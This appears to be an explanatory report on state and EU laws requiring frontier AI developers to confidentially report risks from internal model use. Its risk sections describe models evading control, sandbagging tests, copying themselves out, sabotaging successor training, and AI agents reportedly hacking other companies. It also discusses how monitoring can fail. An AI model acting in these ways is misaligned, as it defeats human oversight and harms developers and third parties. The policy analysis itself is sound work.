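# Confidential reporting duties covering internal use of frontier AI models

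## What internal use is and why governments ask to be told about it

Several laws now require the companies that build the most capable AI models to report confidentially to a government agency on the dangers of models that their own staff use inside the company. California enacted one in September 2025, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union's AI Act contains duties that partly overlap with them. Under the California law, a large developer sends the state a summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months, and the public has no right to see it.

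### Models at work before release

Internal use, which much of the literature calls internal deployment, means a developer running its own model inside the company, for research, coding or any other task. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes it from development, when engineers are still building a tool that nobody relies on, and from external deployment, when customers or the public get access. It counts only systems that are kept entirely inside the organization. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also includes a publicly released model if the company's in-house version has extra capabilities, wider access or weaker safety filters. The wider definition fits California better, because the duty there applies to a large developer's "internal use of its frontier models" and does not require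 the models to be unreleased.

Developers can use a model internally for months before they release it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before launch. The known period for GPT-5 is only three weeks, which is how long outside testers had the model, though OpenAI's own staff may have had it for longer. Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from February 24, 2026, and announced the model six weeks later, on April 7, giving access only to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Delaney and colleagues recount that Anthropic did not plan to offer it for general sale because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own.

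So a company may never release a model, or may release it only to a few partners. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) makes the same distinction between temporary and permanent internal use, and adds Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to the list of models that staff used before the public could. Anthropic put several snapshots of Opus 4.6 to provisional internal use during late-stage training, before the model was finished. Delaney and colleagues also expect companies to grow more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since selling such a model helps competitors. If they are right, the gap between the models a company has and the models it sells will widen.

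### Why a rule triggered by release misses this period

Product regulation usually begins when a product reaches the market, and AI law has followed the same pattern. Under SB 53, for example, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model, but "deploy" means making the model available to a third party for use, and excludes giving outsiders access mainly so that they can evaluate it. A company could therefore use a model throughout its research division for half a year, with outside testers involved, without having to publish a transparency report on it. Kwon and Casper found a similar gap in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 federal bill whose enforcement provisions would apply only once a developer released a system externally.

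When a company releases a model, a regulator learns a good deal about it without asking, because users complain, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors analyze it. None of that happens with a model that only employees can use. Internal systems also lack the version numbers and launch dates to which a regulator might tie an obligation, because engineers can continuously retrain them and connect them to other tools.

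Developers can fairly argue that internal use carries less risk of misuse by strangers, because the users are employees whom the company knows, working in an environment it controls, and there are few of them compared with the public. This does much less to address risks from the model itself, which often has fewer safeguards and more power inside the company than outside. Kwon and Casper describe "helpful-only" versions, built to comply with any request, and internal systems that can read proprietary code, write experimental code and launch training runs. No outside customer gets those permissions. Problems with internal models may also affect later products, since companies use these models to build them.

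### The risks lawmakers name

Loss of control is the danger that California's legislators wrote most plainly into SB 53. Their definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and large developers must explain how they manage the risk that a model in internal use circumvents oversight. Delaney and colleagues describe how a model might deliberately underperform on tests to hide its abilities, copy itself out of the company's systems, or sabotage the training of its successor.

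California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, refers to AI agents that defeated their developers' security protocols and hacked other companies, in some cases without being detected for months. But *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the state said the event fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

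Lawmakers also worry about theft. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. A thief who copies them can remove the safety measures and run the model without the developer's knowledge. Large developers in California must describe how they secure unreleased weights against outsiders and their own people. Delaney and colleagues doubt that an internal model is easier for outside hackers to steal than a public one; it may well be harder. They think the risk particular to internal models comes from insiders, the employees and contractors who already have access and may be working with a foreign government or a criminal group.

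AI could also speed up AI research where nobody outside can see it. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not list this possibility, but the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show compliance with the AI Act, treats the capability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. California may be moving in the same direction. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, November 2026) announced recommendations that would give the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. The announcement includes a warning about "a loss of human visibility into and control of AI technology development".

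In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI generated about 90 percent of the company's internal code. In 2026 Anthropic reported that staff using Mythos Preview had become about four times as productive on average. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) cites this figure as evidence that companies can share such information without giving away details. OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. These figures do not measure the speed of research itself, which is what a government would most like to know, and they are public only because the companies chose to mention them.

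### The terms the laws use

California law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original training run and later fine-tuning. Only large frontier developers, those whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must report on internal use.

Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Slow harm fits this definition awkwardly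 because it is hard to tie to a single incident. Delaney and colleagues, for example, describe sabotage of research that compounds over several generations of models.

A risk assessment is the developer's own study of whether a model could cause such harm and whether the safeguards would hold. Delaney and colleagues propose organizing it as a detective might, around means, motive and opportunity:

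- **Means:** what the model can do, for instance on tests of software engineering or AI research.
- **Motive:** whether it misbehaves when testers give it a tempting chance to do so.
- **Opportunity:** what it has permission to touch, and who is watching.

Much of the argument over SB 53 depends on the difference between this underlying assessment, which the company keeps, and the summary of internal-use risks that it sends to the state.

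A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Whether a safety finding can meet that test is contested, but some of the information a regulator would want clearly comes close. Charnock and colleagues point out that how a company divides its computing power between research and customers could reveal a new training run to rivals. A public-records exemption allows or requires an agency to refuse a request for a document it holds. Californians can normally request state documents under the Public Records Act, but SB 53 exempts reports on internal use from it.

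### What companies report, and to whom

Governments have asked for three kinds of report, and each depends on something different.

- **Periodic risk reports** arrive on a schedule whether or not anything has happened. The developer sets out the dangers it has assessed, so their worth depends on its judgment and candor.
- **Incident reports** follow an event, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. California allows 15 days from discovery in most cases. The duty has no effect if nobody notices the event, or if the event falls outside the legal definition.
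- **Training notices** inform a government that a company is building a model above a certain size. President Biden ordered companies to file them in 2023 under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War era. A notice of this kind leaves little room for spin, but it also conveys little about what the model will be able to do.

The readers differ too. The regulator that receives a report sees the most. Other agencies, in the same state or elsewhere, may have expertise or powers that the regulator lacks, but each time the report is shared, there is another place it can leak from. The public includes the independent researchers best placed to find a mistake, but also competitors and potential attackers.

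Delaney and colleagues would describe a company's defenses against rogue employees in a confidential annex, because publishing the details would help those employees get around them. They consider evidence about the model's own behavior more suitable for a public summary. Charnock and colleagues likewise favor high-level summaries for the public and fuller detail for regulators and trusted outsiders. They also warn that a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, could use published details of the safeguards to evade them.

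### More candor, fewer checks

Governments have turned to reports partly because they do not yet know enough to write detailed rules. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call this an evidence dilemma, because the state may entrench a bad policy if it acts early but leaves society exposed if it waits. They present SB 53 as a way to resolve the dilemma by having companies manage and disclose their risks and public bodies verify their claims.

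Confidentiality makes companies more willing to disclose. A company that must publish its reports has good reason to leave out whatever would embarrass it or help a rival. A confidential channel weakens both reasons but does not remove them because, as Charnock and colleagues concede, the regulator may itself dislike what it reads. Confidentiality also makes reports harder to verify. Kwon and Casper note that California and New York receive summaries without the evaluation data behind them, and they found no independent mechanism in either law for checking those summaries. The September executive order asked for recommendations on that kind of independent check.

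Outside scrutiny can find flaws in a company's safeguards. A researcher from METR, an organization that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Charnock and colleagues. That work depended on private access, which suggests that a check need not be public to be useful. But someone outside the company, with enough skill and time, has to do the checking. The central question about confidential reporting is whether the extra candor and safer handling of dangerous details make up for losing the people who might have spotted errors in a public report.

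### The regimes

New York's governor signed amendments on March 27, 2026 that aligned the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with California's law, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The amended text from the New York State Senate places a dedicated office under the state's financial regulator. Developers will send that office quarterly summaries, which the law firm Wiley describes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July with what the law firm Wilson Sonsini describes as the first state AI law to require independent auditors. The Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) names the agencies that will receive reports.

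Congress has not enacted an equivalent. A House draft from June 2026 would require large developers to disclose catastrophic risks and bar state laws aimed at AI development for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The duties already apply in Europe, but Pistillo considers it an open question whether they cover a model that is never released outside the company.

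| Regime | In force in December 2026? | Who receives the reports | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Yes, since 2026 | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | State of California; AGORA |
| New York: RAISE Act | No; from January 1, 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Davis Wright Tremaine; New York State Senate |
| Illinois: Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | No; most provisions from January 1, 2027 | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; also the Attorney General for incidents | Wilson Sonsini; Illinois Senate GOP |
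| United States: federal law | No general duty; proposals only | No agency yet | Law360 |
| European Union: AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, since August 2, 2025; reach over purely internal models unsettled | AI Office of the European Commission | Kwon and Casper; Delaney and colleagues |

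## California's confidential summaries of internal-use risk

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 already requires developers to report. Developers base their internal-use reports on a public document and submit them to a state portal that very few people can access. The law covers this process in a few short clauses and leaves most of the decisions to the developer.

### The published framework

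Before a large frontier developer reports anything in confidence, it must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten topics for the framework, two of which deal directly with internal use. The developer must describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model "or use it extensively internally" (section 22757.12(a)(4)). It must also describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight (section 22757.12(a)(10)).

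Both paragraphs require only a description and set no test that a model must pass before employees start using it. The Act does not define "extensively", so a developer could decide that a trial with one research team does not count.

The framework still binds the company, because the Act requires a developer to comply with what it has published. In *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, Kodama and Chen (2026) stress that these commitments are legally enforceable. This gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the framework vague, because a precise commitment is easier to break.

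Readers of the Act disagree about whether it requires developers to assess internal use. Inside Global Tech's law-firm blog post *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) notes that the Act does not expressly require assessments of catastrophic risk, while Kodama and Chen read it as requiring large developers to assess and manage such risks. The blog post is right about the text, but a developer could hardly satisfy paragraph (10) by writing that it does not assess internal use, and it must follow whatever process it describes. Courts must also read the Act liberally in light of its purposes. The Act is therefore better read as imposing a duty to assess, though the developer largely decides how demanding that duty is.

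The law does not define "internal use." At a committee hearing on September 11, 2025, Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, spoke of models that companies use internally and have not deployed (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Given his remarks, Inside Global Tech's suggestion that the phrase may refer to updates or modifications to a model seems unlikely. The enacted text also covers released models.

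### What developers have promised

OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* for both California and the EU's Code of Practice. The framework's risk process applies to models deployed externally and "in some cases internally", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. This looks narrower than paragraph (10), which treats circumvention as only one example of internal-use risk. If an employee used an unrestricted internal model to help make a biological weapon, the danger would fit California's definition of catastrophic risk even though the model had not circumvented oversight.

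OpenAI sorts loss-of-control risk into three tiers. A model in the second tier can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, including tests that monitor its written reasoning. A model in the third tier outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer reliably rule out that it is escaping control. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the company may approve a model for continued development and internal use, and it records its reasons. A regulator would learn a good deal from that record, but SB 53 does not require OpenAI to submit it.

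Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and sabotage by AI, and sabotage mainly endangers the company running the model. Anthropic also has a separate voluntary policy that includes recurring risk reports and external review, according to Saman Samadi's *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*. The public may therefore learn more about Anthropic's internal models from what the company publishes voluntarily than from anything SB 53 requires, but Anthropic can change a voluntary policy at any time.

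A framework can be much more specific about timing. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written partly with SB 53 in mind, has a hypothetical developer run light evaluations at set points:

- each time the effective computing power behind the model doubles;
- after each stage of later training;
- before new teams get access;
- before the model gets new tools;
- before the model runs significant internal operations.

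METR's draft also has a separate section for internal-use risk reports. METR offers the draft as an illustration and does not claim that it would reduce risk to an acceptable level. Still, a developer that adopted its trigger points would find it hard to argue that it had no assessment to summarize. California has not yet decided how much detail it expects in the summaries, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues list this among the early choices that will shape how the state manages AI risk for years.

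### One sentence on the summary

Section 22757.12(d) requires a large frontier developer to send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. The developer must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates to the agency in writing.

SB 53 does not specify what the internal-use summary must contain, although it lists the required contents of other reports. When a large developer releases a model, its public transparency report must summarize the risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps taken under the framework. A report of a critical safety incident must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. For the internal-use summary, one company could send twenty pages of test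 results, while another could send a paragraph stating that it had assessed its models and found the risk acceptable, without naming them.

It would not be hard to write a list of questions for developers to answer in their summaries. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, has asked developers whether they restrict staff access to helpful-only models, and whether they log all inputs and outputs of internal models and keep the logs for at least 30 days. A company can answer questions like these in a line each without revealing how it builds its models, and the answers would let Cal OES compare developers.

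The phrase "any assessment" causes a second difficulty, because a developer that completes no assessment during a quarter seems to have nothing to summarize, and the Act does not require it to report that it completed none. A company might also argue that an assessment finding no catastrophic risk falls outside the duty, since the Act defines catastrophic risk as a risk that is already "foreseeable and material". That argument looks weak, because the clause that sets up the portal refers more broadly to assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk". Using the broader phrase in both places would have been better.

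Under the law's text, a developer can choose an alternative to quarterly filing and inform OES of its choice. Kodama and Chen describe the alternative as "arranged with OES", which makes it sound negotiated. The only limit is that the schedule be reasonable. Filing every two years would probably be unreasonable, but it is much less clear whether filing every six months would be.

### No right to the assessment behind it

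SB 53 gives Cal OES no express power to demand the assessment behind a summary. If a summary lacks detail or is unclear, the agency can ask for more information, but the developer can decline. The state might be able to get the assessment by using investigative powers in other laws, and the Attorney General could seek it in a lawsuit, but both routes suit a dispute better than a routine check.

California had considered a stronger arrangement in SB 1047, the broader safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers to hire independent auditors. The bill exempted the auditor's report from public-records requests but entitled the Attorney General to an unredacted copy on request. SB 53 kept the confidentiality but removed the state's access to the full document.

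Section 22757.12(f) lets a developer redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The clause applies to documents a developer "publishes", so it doesn't permit redactions in the unpublished summaries sent to Cal OES.

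Because the developer writes the summary itself, it can leave out a finding instead of redacting it. Unlike a blacked-out paragraph, an omission does not show the reader that something is missing, and the five-year retention rule does not cover the assessment that the summary is based on. The ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk offers some protection, but only if someone notices that the summary and the assessment differ.

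### Who can open the file

Developers use an online portal to confidentially submit critical safety incident reports and periodic summaries of internal-use assessments. The portal's page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, appears under the agency's California Cybersecurity Integration Center. It reproduces the sentence from the statute but has no template for the summary. The linked form may include further questions, though the Act would not clearly oblige a developer to answer them.

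Section 22757.13(b) requires Cal OES to take "all necessary precautions" to restrict summaries to personnel with a specific need to know and to protect them from unauthorized access. The rule covers any report related to internal use, so it probably also applies to an incident report about an internal model. The Act lets the state share incident reports and whistleblower reports with other parts of government, but the provision allowing this does not mention internal-use summaries.

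The Act also doesn't require Cal OES to read the summaries, although the agency "shall review" the incident reports that developers submit. Staff presumably do read the summaries, but the statute doesn't oblige the agency to assess them, reply to developers or act on a worrying one. The annual report that Cal OES must produce from 2027 covers only incidents.

SB 53's quarterly summaries give the state regular information, which is better than a single filing at launch, but the law does not provide for any feedback from the state. This weakens the account in Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, which describes the summaries, incident reports and annual framework updates as a continuous feedback loop. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement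 would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Journalists cannot check summaries that are confidential, so enforcement for internal use would depend on employees and the Attorney General.

What Cal OES can do with the summaries will also depend on its staff. Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since moved to the agency, which suggests that it is recruiting people who know the field. An earlier version of the bill would have sent incident reports to the Attorney General. The state's Department of Justice estimated that it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year to review incidents and enforce that version, according to the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The estimate did not include studying quarterly risk summaries.

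### Why the public cannot ask for it

Section 22757.13(f) exempts three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act: critical safety incident reports, reports of internal-use assessments, and reports from protected employees. Shortly before the law took effect, CalMatters (2025) drew attention to the exemption for incident reports. The exemption covers internal-use summaries just as completely, whatever they contain, and it never expires, even if the company retired the model years ago. Cal OES need not release the harmless parts of a summary or show that disclosure would hurt anyone.

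The confidentiality rule applies only to the state. Under the Act, a developer may publish its own summary, even on the day it files it.

California's constitution requires the legislature to explain any law that limits public access to official records. Section 6 of the bill explains that publishing what these documents contain could endanger the public or "compromise the response to an incident". It does not mention trade secrets, although the rules on redaction and on sharing incident reports do. The omission matters because protecting the public and protecting trade secrets justify withholding different information. Public safety is a good reason to hide how an employee might get around a company's monitoring, but a poor reason to hide that a company assessed its internal models and found nothing alarming, or that it has not assessed them since the spring. Concern about incident response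 applies well to incident reports but only loosely to quarterly summaries.

The reason is also in tension with the Act's opening findings. The legislature declared there that greater transparency can advance accountability, competition and public trust, and that the state needs laws to alert "policymakers and the public" to serious risks from the most advanced systems.

### How the clause changed

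The July 2025 version of the bill would have made the internal-use reports public. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, a large developer would have had to post "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use on its website, on a schedule specified in days in its safety protocol. It could have redacted sensitive passages, but would have had to explain the redactions and keep the originals. A later analysis from the California Legislature shows that the bill still required publication and had extended the requirement to assessments of dangerous capabilities.

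Amendments dated September 5, 2025, about a week before the end of the legislative session, removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and replaced them with confidential summaries to Cal OES. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns". Over the same period, the bill also lost a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and its maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

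The record does not show who asked for confidentiality. Adam Billen of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill, told the September hearing that the last amendments resulted from negotiations with the governor's administration and other stakeholders. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, had argued against publication in general. It warned that detailed transparency reports would take away developers' competitive edge and help malicious actors find weaknesses, but its objection concerned the reports that accompany a release. Wiener presented the confidential route as one of the bill's protections for innovation and mentioned trade-secret redactions in the same answer.

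The amendments narrowed the audience from the public to a few state employees and replaced the full assessment with a summary. The legislature's public-safety reason can justify the smaller audience, but it does not explain the summary, because Cal OES could have received the full assessment under the same need-to-know rule. The reasons for requiring only a summary may include saving both sides some effort and companies' wish to keep the details in-house.

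The committee's analysis gave a strong reason for wanting these reports, noting that the most serious risks may emerge well before release. It also quoted the governor's expert working group, which wanted both policymakers and outside experts to learn what companies know about their own risks, and which cited the tobacco industry's concealment of its research as a warning. The final clause gives policymakers some of this knowledge but gives outside experts none.

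Anthropic endorsed the bill and said the confidential summaries were among the requirements that would formalize what it and many other developers already did. If so, filing them should take these companies little extra work.

### The first year of filings

Little is publicly known about the summaries filed in 2026. Cal OES's portal page gives no count, and there appears to be no public record of which developers filed, how often, or what schedule each chose. A developer filing every quarter would have sent three or four by early December. The secrecy rules protect the contents of a summary, but a list of companies and filing dates would reveal no safety weaknesses or trade secrets. Cal OES could probably publish such a list without a change to the law, and it would at least let the public see whether the duty is working.

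### A worked example

Suppose a large frontier developer trains a model in January, starts using it internally in March and releases it in October. It completes a risk assessment in March and repeats it in June and September. It files on the last day of each quarter, and no reportable incident occurs.

| Month | At the company | What the state learns | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Engineers train the model | Nothing; SB 53 requires no notice of training | Nothing about this model, though the company's general framework is online |
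| February | Staff and outside testers evaluate it | Nothing | Nothing; access for evaluation does not count as deployment |
| March | Employees start using it; the company assesses the risk | First summary, on March 31 | Nothing |
| April | More teams get access | Nothing new | Nothing |
| May | The model gets new tools and permissions | Nothing new | Nothing |
| June | The company assesses the risk again | Second summary, on June 30 | Nothing |
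| July | Internal use continues | Nothing new | Nothing |
| August | Internal use continues | Nothing new | Nothing |
| September | The company prepares the release and assesses the risk again | Third summary, on September 30 | Nothing |
| October | The company releases the model | The public transparency report | The transparency report, with summaries of risk assessments and their results |

The state hears about the model up to a month after employees start using it, and the public waits seven months. This is a favorable case, because it assumes the company mentions the new model in its March summary. The expansion in April and May may matter more than the start in March, because the model can do more damage with more permissions. The state learns of that expansion only at the end of June. If the company had skipped the June assessment, it could have argued that it had nothing to send,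 and Cal OES would have gone six months between summaries.

The October transparency report must give the model's release date but not the date internal use began, so a reader could not tell that the company had already been using the model for seven months. The report must also summarize assessments carried out under the framework. These arguably include the internal-use assessments, since the framework has to cover them, but a company might summarize only those it made for the release.

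A different schedule would change when the state learns of the model. If the company filed every six months, at the end of June and December, Cal OES would first learn of the model four months after employees began using it. If the company filed only once a year, in December, and that counts as a reasonable schedule, Cal OES would receive its first confidential summary two months after the company published its transparency report.

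If the company canceled the release and kept the model for its own researchers, it would have no transparency report to publish in October. Cal OES would still receive summaries for as long as the company assessed the model, but the public might never learn that the model existed.

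## How New York and Illinois vary the California duty

New York and Illinois copied California's central requirement almost word for word. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer will have to give each state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Neither state defined internal use, specified what a summary must contain or gave its agency an express right to see the underlying assessment. The differences are in the provisions around the summary. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives a new office the power to write rules, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, adds an outside auditor.

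| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report on internal use | Large frontier developers | Same | Same |
| What they must send | Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Same | Same |
| Schedule | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the office agrees to | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies; the agency's say is unclear |
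| Usual deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the reports | Cal OES | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; also the Attorney General for incidents |
| Power to make rules | No general power | Broad power, including extra reporting duties | No general power |
| Confidentiality of summaries | Need-to-know access; public-records exemption | Access for authorized staff; public-records exemption with a faulty cross-reference; office may share with other government bodies | Need-to-know access; public-records exemption |
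| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Start of the internal-use duty | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |

### A New York office that can write rules

The legislature's original RAISE Act bill covered models that exceeded both a computing threshold and $100 million in training costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine reports, and much of its text was replaced with California's. The new version is no more specific than California's law about internal use, but it adds a power to fill in the details.

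Under section 1429, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) may adopt rules to implement the Act and "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency. DIGIT could therefore issue a template for the summaries and require a developer to state which models its staff are using, when it last assessed them, and whether a quarter passed without any assessment. Cal OES has no clear power to require this information. DIGIT's power to demand the full assessment is more doubtful, because the legislature chose a summary and a developer would argue that a rule cannot override that choice.

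A New York developer may request a schedule other than quarterly, but DIGIT has to agree to it. A company that wanted to file once a year would have to persuade DIGIT, whereas in California it could set that schedule itself, provided it was reasonable.

New York's confidentiality rules are looser than California's. They require only reasonable precautions, and staff must be "authorized to know" rather than have a specific need to know. DIGIT may pass summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General where appropriate.

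The public-records exemption in section 1422(6) also cites the wrong section. It covers reports of internal-use assessments made under section 1421, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. Someone requesting a summary could therefore argue that the exemption does not cover it. A court would probably reject that argument, because the exemption would otherwise protect almost nothing on internal use, but the legislature could settle the question by correcting the section number.

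Section 1425 leaves a larger gap because it limits the Act to frontier models that are "developed, deployed, or operating" at least partly in New York. A publicly released model will nearly always meet that test. A model that a company trains and uses only in California may not, and New York would then receive no summary about it. If engineers in a Manhattan office also use the model, the Act probably covers it.

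Large frontier developers must also register in New York. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement, which names their owners and contacts, and paying a share of the office's costs. This duty applies whether or not they release a model. DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed statements, but the public will not be able to see whether those companies send their summaries.

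DIGIT has had little time to write a template for the first summaries, which are due in 2027. Hochul proposed the office in January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount*, 2026), and it made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By mid-November, the office had opened registration and Attorney General Letitia James had announced a unit to enforce the Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

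### Illinois starts with the summaries

Illinois stayed closer to California on the summaries themselves. It gave its emergency management agency no general rulemaking power, so developers will decide what to include. The agency's control over timing is unclear. A developer may specify another reasonable schedule and communicate it "with written updates, as appropriate and agreed upon by the Agency", where "agreed upon" could apply to the schedule or only to the updates. The commas in New York's version make clear that the office must agree to the schedule.

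In Illinois, the duty to send summaries has no start date of its own, so it begins when the Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The duty to publish and follow a frontier AI framework starts a year later. Throughout 2027, Illinois will therefore receive summaries of assessments that its own law does not yet require. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

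Illinois has an annual registration duty much like New York's, with a public list of filers. The Act also requires the Attorney General to restrict access to internal-use reports, although developers send these summaries only to the agency. The Attorney General's staff were evidently expected to see some of them.

### How the Illinois audit works

Illinois requires a large frontier developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. California and New York have no equivalent requirement (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

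The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier model safety. The state does not license auditors or approve the choice, so a developer unhappy with a demanding auditor could hire a more lenient one the next year.

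The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the Act. To protect trade secrets and security, the developer may require the auditor to read the materials on the developer's premises, forbid copying or note-taking, and impose confidentiality terms. These restrictions are better than withholding the materials, but a ban on notes would make it hard to compare a long risk assessment with the summary sent to the state.

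The auditor must state in the report whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report also covers the auditor's methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must post a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy on its website, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General. The developer makes the redactions under rules much like California's. It may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must generally describe and justify the cuts.

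State officials can ask for the audit report, but the Act entitles them only to a redacted version, which may contain no more than the one on the website. This is strange, because the same officials already receive internal-use summaries in confidence. The Act also exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public-records requests, so the drafters foresaw that officials might obtain one, perhaps from a cooperative company or through a lawsuit.

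The audit applies to internal use because it covers compliance with section 10 of the Act, which contains the framework's paragraph on internal use, the duty to send summaries and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor should check whether the developer assessed its internal models as it promised in its framework, whether it sent the summaries on time, and whether those summaries fairly reflect the assessments. The auditor cannot check the last point without reading the assessments, so it has a strong claim to see them.

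But the audit checks only whether the developer complies with its framework. If the framework commits the developer to little on internal models, the developer can pass while doing little. The auditor does not have to rerun any tests or decide whether a model is safe. Incident reporting falls under section 15, which is outside the audit's scope.

The published reports could still show whether companies file their summaries at all, a question California has left open. A developer would struggle to justify redacting the fact that it missed two quarterly filings, even if it could justify redacting the details of a test on an internal model. However, the Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first reports might not appear until late 2028 or after.

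### One summary, three filings

A developer covered by all three laws will need to:

- publish a frontier AI framework and, for each release, a transparency report;
- send an internal-use summary to each of the three agencies, or twelve filings a year on the default schedule;
- register every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, and pay a share of each state's costs;
- commission the Illinois audit;
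- report critical safety incidents to each state when they occur.

A company can use one framework for all three states if it writes to New York's standard. New York and California have almost identical requirements for frameworks and transparency reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes them as identical, but New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in the transparency report to be machine-readable.

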